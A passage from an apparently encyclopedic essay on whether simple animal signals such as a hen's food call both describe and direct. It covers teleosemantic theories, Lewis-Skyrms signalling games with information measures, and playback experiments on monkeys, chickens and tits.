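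Ward contrasts her account with that of Carolyn Price, who thinks that directive content is needed only where the same movement can serve different functions. A person may raise an arm to wave to a friend or to keep the sun out of their eyes, and only their goal explains why the movement was appropriate on a given occasion. On this view, if chicks run to the hen for warmth or safety as well as food, a command to come and eat would explain what a particular run was for. If they run to her only for food, there would be nothing for a command to explain.

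Ward objects that a bacterium may use the same tail movements to escape danger and to find food, and that this alone can't show that it contains commands, however simple its insides are. She also describes an animal that only ever navigates to return to its birthplace. Price sees no need for a represented goal here, but Ward thinks there could be one if the same state makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air. Ward's account also seems the better one for the hen's call, since a chick that can find its way round obstacles would need the same abilities whether or not it also ran to its mother for warmth.

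### More than one right answer

The dispute so far has been about whether the hen's call has one kind of content or two, but it is also unclear exactly what either content would be. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that in simple cases there may be no single correct answer, and that this is a fact about the representations, not a fault in the theory.

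His main example is the frog's signal. The frog responds to small, dark, moving things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to eat. All three conditions help explain why the frog's visual system survived. The signal is more likely to be true if it means "small, dark, moving thing", but more useful to the frog when true if it means "food". Some philosophers prefer the first kind of content because the frog can't tell a fly from a passing pellet. Others, including Millikan, prefer contents nearer to the second because they make sense of what the frog does.

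Attempts to choose between these contents run into two problems. If the content must be close to what triggers the signal, the signal might represent only a pattern of light on the frog's retina. If the content must include everything success depends on, it becomes absurdly detailed. In the philosopher Karen Neander's example, a male hoverfly's chase contributes to later generations only if the female is fertile and survives to lay eggs, so he would be misrepresenting a female who is about to be eaten by a bat.

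Bergman notes that the philosophers in this dispute disagree about which answers a good theory should give, although none of them thinks the frog's signal represents pellets or distant helicopters. He argues that the best explanation is that the signal has several contents, and that a complete description would list them all. He cites pushmi-pullyu states as a case where philosophers already accept that one state can have more than one content.

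In 2021 Bergman also compared this indeterminacy with vagueness, since a word like "bald" can be useful without having a precise meaning. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon. This removes one reason to think indeterminacy is harmless, but it doesn't affect the argument from disagreement. He now proposes to judge indeterminate theories by the same standards as other theories of content, which are whether they account for the contents people ordinarily attribute and whether those contents can explain what people expect them to explain.

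Suppose the hen calls her chicks to a pebble that looks like grain. If the call means "food here", it is false. If it means "small, grain-like thing here", it is true, and the mistake is about what the chicks can get from the pebble. Bergman would list both contents, so on this view it is uncertain whether even this simple mistake makes the call false.

He discusses only descriptive content, but the directive side of the call seems to have the same structure. The chicks run towards the sound to reach the hen, reach her to eat, and eat to be nourished. A chick that runs over and wanders off has satisfied some of these aims but not others.

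Uncertainty about how to word each of the call's contents doesn't make it uncertain whether the call should match the world or the world should match the call. So it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether the call describes or directs. Someone who finds Anscombe's slip of paper and can't discover whether it was a shopping list or an inventory doesn't know whether the list or the goods are at fault when they don't match. With the hen, this is clear in some cases, such as when the chicks ignore a call over good grain and so are the ones at fault.

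According to Bergman, beliefs mostly escape the problem because they take part in many inferences. Suppose a frog could learn to ignore small dark things after hearing the pop of a pellet gun. If its signal meant "small, dark, moving thing", learning to hold back the signal would make the frog worse at representing but better at getting food. It is more natural to say that the signal meant something like "fly" or "food" all along. Similarly, if a chick learned to disregard calls from a hen that often calls over pebbles, that would be a reason to say that the state the call produces in the chick is about food.

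Bergman also argues that if a state has many possible uses, its content can't be the success conditions of any one use. For a belief, the remaining candidate is the condition that all its uses depend on, such as the umbrella being in the closet. So the features that separate a belief from a directive also seem to give it a more definite descriptive content.

A more sceptical response is that it is a mistake to translate the call at all. One could say that the call's content consists in its tracking food and moving chicks, but that no English sentence has that content, whether it is a statement, an order or the two joined by "and". "There's food here, come and eat" would then be a rough gloss. This fits Millikan's remark that no part of a bee's dance stands for the sun or the nectar, and it avoids the question of whether the hen means "food" or "grain". But it is then less clear when the call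 is false. A supporter would have to define error by how the call is supposed to track food, which brings back the choice between food and grain-like things.

### What would settle the matter

For Millikan, the content of the hen's food call depends on whether selection kept the call only because it brought chicks to food. Watching chicks today is relevant only as evidence of why the call survived in the past.

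The test of whether a chick can isolate half a content concerns what the chick can do now, so it can conflict with Millikan's view. Suppose some chicks can store "food there" and use it later, but this ability is a side effect of better memory and has never helped explain why hens call. By the isolation test, a chick that uses the stored content in its own inference no longer has an undivided state. On Millikan's account, the call still has only the function of bringing chicks to food at once. Even so, the chick might acquire a separate descriptive state if learning can give the stored information its own function.

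Ward's view makes a different experiment important, in which a researcher puts a fence between the hen and her chicks. If the chicks look for a way round it when she calls, this supports the claim that the call directs, whereas pushing against the wire would make the call look more like a trigger. Ward would accept evidence from situations no chick has been in before, since the state needs only to be capable of producing the outcome in different ways. But even if the chicks went round the fence, this would not show whether the call also describes.

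Bergman would not expect any experiment to pick out a single content for a simple signal. Offering hens grain, pebbles and painted beads would show what makes them call, and measuring the chicks' growth would show what the calls are good for, but both results belong in the complete description. Narrowing the list of possible contents would take evidence of learning, or of uses beyond the original one.

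Artiga's dispute with the pushmi-pullyu account is the hardest to settle by experiment. The call has the same history and produces the same behaviour in the chicks on both that account and the Simple Account, which differ only in whether they count one of the call's effects as a content. Artiga thinks philosophers should decide by comparing how much each account explains. On his terms, directive content would gain support from a detailed explanation of how a state that both describes and directs could give rise to one that only directs.

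## Statements and commands in signalling games

Signalling games are simple mathematical models of communication, and a natural place to look for the explanation Artiga wants. In the simplest game, every signal that the players use successfully seems both to describe and to direct. Several philosophers and economists have extended this game to find out when a signal would only describe or only direct.

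### The simplest game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver, who can't see the state, sees the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act. If the receiver does it, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0, so the sender has no reason to mislead the receiver.

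Suppose the sender is a hen and the receivers are her chicks. The states are food and no food, which are equally likely, the signals are a call and silence, and the acts are coming and staying. The hen and chicks get a payoff of 1 every time if she calls exactly when there is food and they come exactly when she calls. They would do equally well if she called exactly when there was no food and they came exactly when she was silent. Lewis calls each of these combinations a signalling system. Calls have no meaning before the game starts, so only the players' habits make the call, rather than silence, stand for food.

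A signalling system is stable because a player who changed strategy alone would do worse. Some combinations in which the players don't communicate are also stable. If the hen always calls and the chicks always come, they succeed half the time, and neither side gains by changing alone.

In a signalling system, the hen calls in exactly one state and the chicks respond with exactly one act. Anyone who knew the system could infer from a call alone that there is food and that the chicks will come, so "there is food" and "come here" are equally good translations, as Lewis noticed. The economists Blume and Board (2009), in *Language Barriers*, define a signal's indicative meaning as the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning as the act it leads to. In the hen's game, both are definite. The philosopher William Harms, who combined Millikan's theory with signalling games,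 calls this double content "primitive content". Artiga could still say that the call describes food and merely causes the chicks to come, and nothing in the game would prove him wrong.

Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms removed this assumption. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses an equation called the replicator dynamics, on which a strategy spreads through a population in proportion to how much better it does than the average. Let *x* be the share of hens that call for food, while the rest call for no food, and let *y* be the share of chicks that come to calls, while the rest come to silence. A hen that calls for food succeeds with a share *y* of the chicks she meets, and a hen that does the opposite succeeds with 1 − *y*. The shares then change as follows:

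d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(2*x* − 1)

If more than half of the chicks come to calls, hens that call for food become more common. If more than half of the hens call for food, chicks that come to calls become more common. Almost every starting mixture ends in one of the two signalling systems.

Learning can have the same result. Skyrms imagines that the sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. They draw balls to decide what to do, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind just drawn. This process provably reaches a signalling system with probability one when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. So signals with a double content can arise between creatures that have no beliefs about each other and no intention to communicate.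 This is less certain to happen if one state is much more likely than the other, because populations then often settle on ignoring signals and doing whatever suits the more likely state.

### Which side deliberates

Lewis suggested that a signal is indicative if the receiver has to deliberate about what to do and the sender doesn't, and imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver mustn't. For example, a friend who has looked up the train times may pass them on and leave the choice of train to the traveller. A doctor usually works out what treatment a patient needs and tells the patient to take it. If the players' behaviour fits both descriptions, Lewis calls the signal neutral.

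Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, builds this idea into a game. In each state, the sender chooses which signal to send and whether to deliberate, and the receiver chooses which act to do and whether to deliberate. He uses "deliberation" for any process that takes in information and produces an output, which could happen even in a cell.

Huttegger's game has two states. In one, perhaps because a predator is close, the sender should deliberate and the receiver should act immediately. In the other, perhaps because the predator is far away, the receiver should deliberate. The players earn 1 only if the receiver does the right act and the right side deliberates. Each side has 16 strategies. There are 54 equilibria in which nobody randomises, but only two are strict, meaning that any player who alone changed strategy would do worse. In both, one signal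 is imperative and the other is indicative. Huttegger's simulated populations always reached one of these two equilibria, each about half the time, and he proved a matching result for a continuous version of the dynamics.

He then relaxed the payoffs so that the players could still succeed when the wrong side deliberated, earning a half on average. The two best equilibria each arose in about 40% of simulations, and four others arose in about 5% each. In those four, either the sender always deliberated and the population used only imperatives, or the receiver always did and it used only indicatives. The distinction between imperatives and indicatives matters less as the payoff for letting the wrong side deliberate rises towards 1. If it makes no difference who deliberates, the game is the same as Lewis's.

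These results show that simple processes can sort signals into two kinds if the situation rewards it. They don't explain why it would, since Huttegger's payoffs specify from the start who should deliberate in each state. The first model also leaves out the case that matters most for Millikan. Her hen and chicks seem to respond directly, without much deliberation on either side, but in this model players earn nothing if neither deliberates.

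According to Chen's *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (2025), Kevin Zollman made a different objection in 2011. In Huttegger's best equilibria, each signal still makes both the state and the act certain. Zollman thinks an indicative should give perfect information about the state but not about the act, and an imperative should do the reverse.

### Information about states and about acts

On Skyrms's account, a signal carries information about a state if the state's probability given the signal differs from its prior probability. It also carries information about the receiver's act if it changes the probabilities of the acts. Information about the state depends on how well the sender's signals distinguish states, and information about the act depends on how much the receiver's behaviour varies with the signals.

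*Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith 2012) sets out the formula Skyrms uses to measure how much information a signal carries. For each state, we divide its probability given the signal by its probability without the signal, and take the base-2 logarithm. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by the state's probability given the signal. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the probability of food is ½ before the hen calls and 1 afterwards, the call carries log₂(1 ÷ ½), or one bit, of information about food.

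Three versions of the hen's game, invented here as an illustration, show how information about the state and about the act can differ.

- **Game A.** This is the original game. The hen calls if there is food, and the chicks come if she calls.
- **Game B.** The hen calls if there is food, but the chicks come only if they are also hungry, which they are half the time.
- **Game C.** There may be food or not, and a hawk nearby or not, and the four combinations are equally likely. The hen calls only if there is food and no hawk, and the chicks always come when she calls.

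In game B, the chicks come a quarter of the time. Before any signal, the uncertainty about whether they will come is 0.811 bits, which is less than one bit because they are more likely to stay. After silence they always stay, so no uncertainty remains. After a call they come half the time, which leaves one bit. The hen calls half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, and the signal removes 0.311 bits on average.

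In game C, the four combinations give two bits of uncertainty about the state. A call removes all of it, while silence leaves three combinations open, or 1.585 bits. Since the hen is silent three-quarters of the time, an average of 1.189 bits remains, so the signal removes 0.811 bits on average.

| Game | Uncertainty about the state | Removed by the signal | Uncertainty about the act | Removed by the signal |
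|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1 bit (100%) | 1 bit | 1 bit (100%) |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit (100%) | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits (38%) |
| C | 2 bits | 0.811 bits (41%) | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits (100%) |

On these averages, the signals in game B look more like statements and those in game C more like commands. This is because the chicks in game B act on both the call and their own hunger, whereas the hen in game C has already taken the hawk into account and the chicks just obey.

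But the averages combine two signals that differ, calling and staying silent. In game C, a call makes it certain that there is food and no hawk, so it is as informative about the state as a signal could be. Silence in that game resembles a pure command, since the chicks always stay but the reason could be a hawk, a lack of food or both. In game B, the call resembles a pure statement, since the chicks may or may not come, while silence makes it certain both that there is no food and that they will stay. The call in game C and silence in game B therefore describe and direct at once, as fully as the original call does.

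The amounts of information also depend on how we divide up states and acts. If we distinguish only "safe food" from everything else, game C has two states, and its signals remove all the uncertainty about them. If we count "come if hungry" as a single response, the signals in game B remove all the uncertainty about the chicks' response. Game B differs from game A only if we have a reason to treat the chicks' hunger separately from their response to the call. One reason would be that hunger also affects their behaviour at other times, for example by making them scratch for food without a call. Deciding whether to separate the two is close to asking whether the chicks have a split system, so the measure can't replace an investigation of how the chicks work.

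Godfrey-Smith doubts that information about acts is a kind of content. A receiver can use information about the world to decide what to do, but it seems to have no use for information about how likely its own acts have become. He suggests that simple signals instead have imperative content, such as "do X", and mentions Millikan's view that they both describe and direct.

A variant of the hen's game supports his doubt. Suppose the chicks could see the food for themselves, came because they saw it, and ignored the hen. Given her call, it would still be certain that they would come, but she wouldn't be directing them to do anything. This can't happen in Lewis's game, because the receivers can't see the state, but the variant shows that a signal can carry information about an act without helping to produce it.

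### Two receivers

Zollman's own model, which Chen describes abstractly, has one sender and two receivers who have to do different things. For example, suppose a captain on a hill can see whether the enemy is coming by the north road or the south road. If they are coming from the north, the northern squad should fight and the southern squad should guard the camp. If they are coming from the south, the squads should swap roles. The captain has a red flag and a blue flag, and can show each squad a different one.

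One solution is to show both squads the red flag if the enemy is in the north and the blue flag if the enemy is in the south, and let each squad work out its own role. Red makes the enemy's location certain but not the act, because one squad fights and the other guards the camp. By Zollman's criterion, the flags are indicative. Another solution is to show red to the squad that should fight and blue to the other. A squad that sees red then fights, but the enemy might be on either road, so the flags are imperative.

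This seems to improve on the simplest game, because the same players with the same interests can arrive at either kind of signal, and the captain's flags, averaged across the squads, have only one kind of information in each case. But each squad's own signals still have both kinds. In the solution with imperative flags, the northern squad sees red only when the enemy is in the north, so for that squad red is as closely tied to where the enemy is as to what the squad should do. In the solution with indicative flags, the northern squad always fights when it sees red.

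This matters because Millikan determines a signal's content by how its consumer uses it. If each squad counts as a separate consumer, Zollman's model explains why a signal that many receivers share might have one general translation, but each squad's own response could remain pushmi-pullyu. If the squads count as a single type of consumer, because all soldiers have the same training, then the average is what matters. In the solution with imperative flags, every soldier could have learned the same rule, to fight when he sees red. That rule contains no reference to the enemy's position, so calling red a command seems reasonable.

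All of the flags are indicative in one of the model's solutions and imperative in the other, so the model doesn't produce a population that uses both kinds of signal.

### Uncertain vocabularies

Blume and Board separate the state from the act in another way, by making the players uncertain about how well they share a language. Suppose a dog is lost at a random point on a one-mile road. The sender knows where it is, and the receiver has to choose a point to go to. Both lose in proportion to the square of the distance between that point and the dog. The sender can always stay silent, and she may also have a word for "far", but the receiver doesn't know whether she does.

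If the sender is equally likely to have the word or lack it, the formulas in *Language Barriers* imply that a sender who has it uses it when the dog is more than about 0.62 miles along the road. The receiver goes to 0.81 miles when he hears the word and to 0.43 miles when he hears nothing. The second figure is a compromise, since he would go to 0.31 miles if he knew that the sender had the word and chose not to use it, and to 0.5 miles if he knew that she didn't have it.

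The silence therefore leads to one definite act, but what it indicates about the dog depends on the sender's vocabulary. In another example, the sender has either two or three signals, and she doesn't know whether the receiver knows how many. Suppose that she is equally likely to have two or three, and that he is equally likely to know or not know. When a sender with three signals sends the one for a dog near the start of the road, the receiver goes to about 0.17 miles if he knows that she has three and to about 0.22 miles if he doesn't, so the act that follows the signal is uncertain too.

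Blume and Board conclude that an imperfectly shared language disrupts both indicative and imperative meanings, even when the players want the same thing. A signal can still have both kinds of content, but the exact double meaning in Lewis's game depends on each player knowing how the other uses the signals. For example, if a chick can't tell how many different calls its mother can make, the meaning of her silence may be unclear, even though the chick always responds to it in the same way.

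### Marking the difference

These models all distinguish signals by how creatures use them or by what the signals make probable. Franke (2012), in *On Assertoric and Directive Signals and the Evolution of Dynamic Meaning*, argues that models should instead use the criteria by which linguists distinguish types of clause across languages. According to Chen, Franke finds the appeal to deliberation strange because field linguists don't decide whether a sentence is imperative by checking whether the speaker deliberated. Chen replies that Huttegger also had animal signals in mind, and that the objection doesn't clearly apply to those.

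Franke offers one model that separates statements from commands by what they denote and another that separates them by their effects on a conversation. He argues that the second requires an addition to the usual framework. An order changes what the hearer is supposed to do, so norms have to evolve in the model together with meanings. If a command requires such a norm, the hen's call is a command only if the chicks are supposed to do something when they hear it. Millikan could answer that they are supposed to come, because selection gave the call the function of making them come, but this is a weaker sense of "supposed to" than the one that applies to a soldier given an order.

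Chen thinks that Huttegger and Zollman miss two features of human language. English usually marks the difference between "The door is closed" and "Close the door" by changing the sentence, for example by leaving out the subject. The two sentences also share some content, since both are about the door being closed. In Huttegger's and Zollman's models, signals have no parts, so they can't mark the difference this way, and no indicative has the same content as an imperative.

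In Chen's model, signals have two parts. The sender sees two facts, and the receiver sees a third that the sender can't see. Sometimes the sender's first fact is enough to determine the right act. At other times, the right act also depends on what the receiver sees, just as which way to turn for a town in the east depends on which way the car is facing. The sender's second fact is which of these two cases applies.

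In the solutions that interest Chen, one part of the signal indicates the fact relevant to the act, and the other indicates whether the receiver needs to look at anything else. Chen interprets the second part as marking the signal as imperative if the receiver can act without looking, and indicative if the receiver has to look. An imperative and an indicative signal can share the part that indicates the relevant fact. Eight of the game's 24 best equilibria are solutions of this kind, and simulated learners who reached one of the 24 reached one of these eight about a third of the time. The other sixteen work equally well for both sides, but at least one part of the signal doesn't correspond to any single fact.

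Chen accepts that someone could interpret the marker as just another description of whether the receiver's own observation matters, which would make all the signals indicative. Chen suggests that this interpretation would be less attractive if the receiver had to decide whether to look, but leaves that extension for later work.

By Zollman's criterion, Chen's imperatives aren't purely imperative, because a signal with the imperative marker makes both the relevant fact and the right act certain. Such a signal looks much more like the hen's call. Signals with the indicative marker do have only one kind of content, because the act depends on something else that the receiver sees. So the model may be better evidence for how pure descriptions could separate from pushmi-pullyu signals than for how pure commands could. Artiga found the same imbalance when he considered restricting directive content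 to states that are coupled to a response.

### Content that explains why signalling persists

Information has another limitation as an account of content. Suppose the chicks respond to the hen's calls in exactly the wrong way, always coming when there is no food and always staying away when there is some. The chicks never get fed, but as Skyrms points out, the calls still carry as much information as possible about both the state and the act, because the hen gives a different call in each state and the chicks respond differently to each call.

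In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch argues that Skyrms's account also has difficulty with misrepresentation, and proposes a modified version. If a signal's content is just whatever the signal makes probable, then a signal that sometimes occurs without food is only weaker evidence of food, and it is hard to see how it could ever be false.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) argue in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that signals can have a second kind of content, which they call functional content. A signal has functional content only if selection or learning keeps the players' strategies stable and the receiver responds differently to it than to some other signal. Its functional content is the state or states that help explain this stability.

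Functional content is calculated by comparing payoffs. The baseline is what each player would get on average if the receiver ignored all signals and did whatever was best overall. A state is part of a signal's functional content if the sender sends the signal in that state and both players then do better than this baseline, given how the receiver responds. Each state's weight depends on how probable it is given the signal and on how much the players gain, using the smaller gain if the two differ.

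In the hen's original game, the baseline is one half, because chicks that always came would succeed half the time. The call leads to a payoff of 1 when there is food, so its functional content is "food". This way of assigning content is a more exact version of Papineau and Millikan's theory, and here the functional content matches the informational content.

The two kinds of content can also differ. Suppose there are three equally likely states (grain on the ground, worms below it, and a hawk overhead), and the right acts are pecking, digging and hiding, respectively. The hen gives the same call for grain and worms, and the chicks sometimes peck and sometimes dig in response. The call makes grain and worms equally likely. Without signals, the chicks would succeed a third of the time. If they peck after 80% of these calls, they do better than this when there is grain and worse when there are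 worms. On the calculation that Shea and colleagues give for a game with this structure, the functional content is just "grain". If the chicks peck after 60% of the calls, the content is 80% grain and 20% worms. The hen behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference in the call's descriptive content comes entirely from what the chicks do.

Functional content also allows for deception. Shea and colleagues consider males that can perform a costly display to attract females. A female gets a payoff of 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one, and 1 from refusing. Any male gets 2 from mating and 1 otherwise, minus the cost of the display, which is 0.25 for high-quality males and 0.5 for low-quality ones. In one equilibrium, all high-quality males and some low-quality males display, and females accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male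 that displays gets 1.5 on average before subtracting the cost and 1 afterwards, the same as he would get by not displaying.

Half of the displays in this equilibrium come from low-quality males, so a display doesn't rule out either kind of male. But females gain only from accepting high-quality males, so the functional content of the display is "high quality". When a low-quality male displays, the signal is false, and if the female accepts him, he has deceived her.

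Shea and colleagues define functional content only for states of the world. We could define a parallel content for acts by finding the responses to a signal that help to keep the players' strategies stable. In the hen's original game, this would be coming to the hen. But it would add nothing new, because the original calculation already starts with what the receiver does and finds the states in which doing it is beneficial. Someone who agrees with Artiga can accept all the calculations and say that the act explains why the signal means what it does without being part of what it means.

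### When interests conflict

Shea and colleagues reinterpret a game described by Skyrms that has three equally likely states. In the first two, the sender and receiver prefer different acts. The receiver gets 10 from an act that suits only the actual state, but the sender gets 2. A third act, which works in both of these states, gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8. In the remaining state, they agree about which act is best.

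In equilibrium, the sender uses one signal for both of the first two states, and the receiver responds with the third act. The receiver would do better if he knew which of the two states held, but the sender gains by not telling him. Skyrms counts this as deception. Shea and colleagues think the sender is only withholding information, because the signal's content is that one of the two states holds, which is true whenever the sender uses it.

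By Zollman's criterion, though, this signal is an imperative, since it makes the act certain and leaves the state uncertain. So a conflict of interest can produce a command-like signal even when there is only one receiver and no one has assigned the sender to deliberate in advance. The example also shows how hard it is to find a purely directive signal, because this one still has a functional content, "the first state or the second", which a defender of the view that every signal describes could cite. The description is vague about the distinction the receiver cares about, but it is true or false.

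*Indicative versus Imperative Meaning in Cheap-Talk Games* (Sémirat, 2024) presents a laboratory experiment designed to study how people interpret signals when interests conflict. In a cheap-talk game, sending a message does not directly affect either player's payoff. The sender has private information, called a type, and the receiver chooses an action after reading the message. In theory the messages have no meaning of their own, so swapping them would make no difference. Sémirat wanted to test whether players nonetheless treat a message as standing for a type, which he calls indicative meaning, or for an action, which he calls imperative meaning.

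Statements and commands can differ when the sender and receiver want different things. Suppose the sender sees a number from 1 to 10 and wants the receiver to choose a slightly higher one, while the receiver wants to match the number exactly. A message of "7" could then mean that the number is 7 or that the receiver should choose 7. If both players wanted to match the number, the two meanings would lead to the same choice.

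The experiment took place in February 2024 with 386 participants. Sémirat compared two treatments, one with a conflict over which action should go with which type and one without, to see whether either meaning emerged more readily. In two further treatments, he first let players coordinate only on a meaning he had imposed, then introduced a conflict to see whether one meaning lasted longer than the other. He was still analysing the data when he described the study, but reported that first results suggest the two meanings are related to coordination and conflict. He did not report which meaning went with which condition, or how large any difference was.

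## What animal calls and bee dances show

Signalling games show how a signal could come to describe and direct at once, but not whether any animal's signals do. Millikan lists vervet monkeys' alarm calls, chickens' predator calls and the honeybee's dance as probable pushmi-pullyu representations, assuming that they connect directly with what the receiver does. Most of the evidence on this assumption comes from experiments in which biologists play recorded calls to animals through hidden loudspeakers. If a call triggers behaviour directly, receivers should respond to it in much the same way whatever else they know. If they extract information from it, their response should depend on what they already know and what else is happening.

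The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because a trigger can have conditions attached, as with the rat that presses its lever only when hungry. So one exception to a fixed response doesn't show much. The number of exceptions we would have to build into the trigger to explain the animals' behavior matters more.

### Alarm calls in monkeys

In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) report the best-known playback experiment, on three groups of wild vervets in Kenya. In 88 trials, they played a leopard, eagle or snake alarm from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around, and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after. When the monkeys were on the ground, at least one ran into a tree in 8 of 19 trials with leopard alarms, 2 of 14 with eagle alarms and 2 of 19 with snake alarms. At least one looked up in half of the eagle trials, and at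 least one looked down in 14 of the 19 snake trials. The differences remained when the researchers varied the length of the calls and made them equally loud, so the monkeys weren't just reacting to length or loudness, which can reflect how agitated a caller is.

The monkeys' responses varied more than summaries of the experiment often imply. In 11 of the 19 trials that played leopard alarms to monkeys on the ground, no monkey ran into a tree. After every type of alarm, the monkeys looked towards the loudspeaker and scanned their surroundings, as if they wanted more evidence. Their responses also depended on where they were. After eagle alarms, monkeys on the ground ran into dense bushes in 6 of 14 trials, and monkeys in trees ran out of the trees in 5 of 17. This suggests that the eagle alarm is tied to the outcome of getting out of an eagle's reach rather than to a particular movement, so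 it may meet Ward's condition for a command.

The monkeys' response is also compatible with a purely descriptive call, since a monkey that learned there was an eagle nearby would do the same things. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) point out in *Vervets revisited* that it remained unclear whether an eagle alarm referred to a kind of raptor, an escape strategy or both. Millikan would say both, but the experiment doesn't favour her answer over the others.

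Later experiments changed what the listeners knew before they heard the call. Male vervets in South Africa give very similar barks to predators on the ground and to rivals in fights between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played such a bark to eight adult females. Each female heard the same recording once during a fight with a neighbouring group, while she was at least 30 metres from the front line and taking no part. She also heard it once when there had been no such encounter for at least two hours. During the fights, the females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and less time on alert.

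The evidence is modest because the experiment used only eight females and two recordings, both of the same male. No female ran for a tree or bush in either condition, so the experiment shows that circumstances affect how much attention a bark gets, but not that they change how monkeys escape. The paper also contains conflicting accounts of which condition made the females startle. Still, the main result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bark always directs listeners to do the same thing.

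A simple condition on the trigger, such as "ignore barks during a fight", could produce the same result. Deshpande once saw a jackal stalk a monkey that had stayed out of a fight between two groups. Several monkeys at the front saw the jackal and gave alarm calls, but the monkeys that weren't fighting barely reacted, and the jackal's target escaped up a tree only at the last moment. Those monkeys may have wrongly inferred that the calls were about the fight, or they may have stopped responding to barks altogether, so the observation fits both explanations.

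Price and Fischer (2013), in *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey*, found signs that a call can have a fast effect and a slower one. Female green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, give similar-sounding chirps to leopards and snakes. A statistical analysis of the recordings assigned only 75% of the chirps to the right predator. Price and Fischer tested ten monkeys in Senegal, each in seven conditions. In three, the monkeys heard birdsong, a leopard chirp or a snake chirp without first seeing a model predator. In the other four, they saw a model leopard or snake up to an hour before hearing either chirp.

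Leopard chirps made the monkeys more likely to climb above two metres, and the models had no significant effect on this. But the monkeys were more likely to stay in the tree for over 200 seconds if they had seen the model leopard. Price and Fischer suggest that the monkeys may have used their earlier knowledge to interpret the call more precisely, or that this knowledge affected a separate, later decision about when to come down. Either way, the chirp could act almost as a trigger at first and then as one piece of evidence among several. Price and Fischer add that with ten monkeys they could have missed a small effect of the models on climbing. Leopard chirps are also longer and start higher in pitch, which often goes with a more agitated caller, so the monkeys might have been responding to urgency rather than to leopards as such.

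The time between the model and the call may matter. Price and Fischer mention an experiment in which Diana monkeys' responses to guinea fowl alarm calls did depend on which predator the researcher had simulated, after an interval of only five minutes. Guinea fowl presumably didn't evolve their calls to inform monkeys, so the monkeys must get what they can from the calls without being the consumers that shaped them.

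### Hens that already know about the food

Millikan's example is a hen calling her chicks, but the most informative experiments on chickens test how adult hens respond to the calls males give when they find food. Evans and Evans, in *Chicken food calls are functionally referential*, asked whether hens respond because they expect food or because the call indicates something social, such as that the male is unlikely to be aggressive. They compared food calls with alarm calls that sound similar and with contact calls that males give in similar social circumstances. Only food calls made hens look down at the ground as they do before pecking. Food calls had no special effect on whether hens approached. So if this call directs hens to do anything, it seems to be to look for food and not, as in Millikan's translation of the hen's call to her chicks, to come.

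In *Representational signalling in birds* (2006), Evans and Evans then tested whether looking down is a reflex, using 17 hens. In half the tests a hen found a little corn before hearing a male's food call, and in the other half she found none. According to Science News' *Chicken Speak*, hens that had already found corn searched the ground for less than 3 seconds, while the others searched for 7.5 seconds on average. The corn didn't change how the hens responded to a male's alarm call for an intruder on the ground, so it hadn't just made them less responsive to all calls. Evans and Evans concluded that the food call makes hens retrieve information about food, which is of no use to a hen that already knows about it.

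Alternatively, the hens may have searched less because they were less hungry. Science News Explores' *Chicken talk* reports that they found only three kernels, too few to fill them up. This makes hunger a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a small treat might briefly reduce even a hungry bird's urge to search. The call may also trigger searching unless the hen has just found food, which wouldn't require her to compare what the call indicates with what she knows.

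A better test would make the call only partly redundant with what the hen already knows. For example, she might find corn in one corner of the yard and then hear a food call from another. A hen that used the call as information about where food is would have a reason to search the second corner, but a hen with the conditional trigger would not. Even a positive result would not show that she could put the information to a different use, which the isolation test requires.

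Hens also give the food call when they expect a reward other than food. *Hens vary their vocal repertoire and structure* describes an experiment in which twelve hens learned that different sounds were followed by mealworms, ordinary food, a tray of material for dustbathing, or nothing. The hens gave food calls during the 15 seconds before each reward arrived, and they gave the most before the dustbath. This doesn't show that Millikan is wrong to assume the call is about food, because the experiment measured only what made hens call when they expected a reward, not which effects of the call explain its survival. If calling chicks to a dustbath has also helped to preserve the call, its content would be broader than food. If not, a call before a dustbath is false, like an eagle call given at a passing cloud.

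### A call that changes what birds look for

Japanese tits, close relatives of the great tit, have a special alarm call for snakes. In an experiment published in 2018, the biologist Toshitaka Suzuki played this call to wild tits while pulling a short stick along the ground or up a tree trunk so that it moved like a snake. The tits approached the stick. They mostly ignored it if they heard other calls or if it didn't move like a snake. Suzuki concluded that the call brings to mind a visual image of a snake, which the birds use to search for one.

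The call here changes how the bird treats something else it sees, rather than producing a movement. A fixed trigger is therefore an unlikely explanation, because what the bird does depends on what it finds. But Millikan could accept this result. The call could describe a snake nearby and direct the bird to look for it, and the search would need some specification of what a snake looks like. It is less clear that the birds need an image. The call might just make them more sensitive to a kind of movement, just as a person who has heard a mosquito notices drifting specks.

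Suzuki's earlier work on the same species found that adults and nestlings respond differently to the snake call. Adults search, while nestlings that hear their parents give the call jump out of the nest hole, which a snake could enter. Nestlings crouch instead when they hear the call for crows, which reach in from outside. The snake call is therefore tied to one kind of threat but to more than one act. By Zollman's criterion, it looks like a statement when we average over its receivers, though each receiver's own response could still be undivided, as with the captain's flags.

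### Bees that ignore the dance

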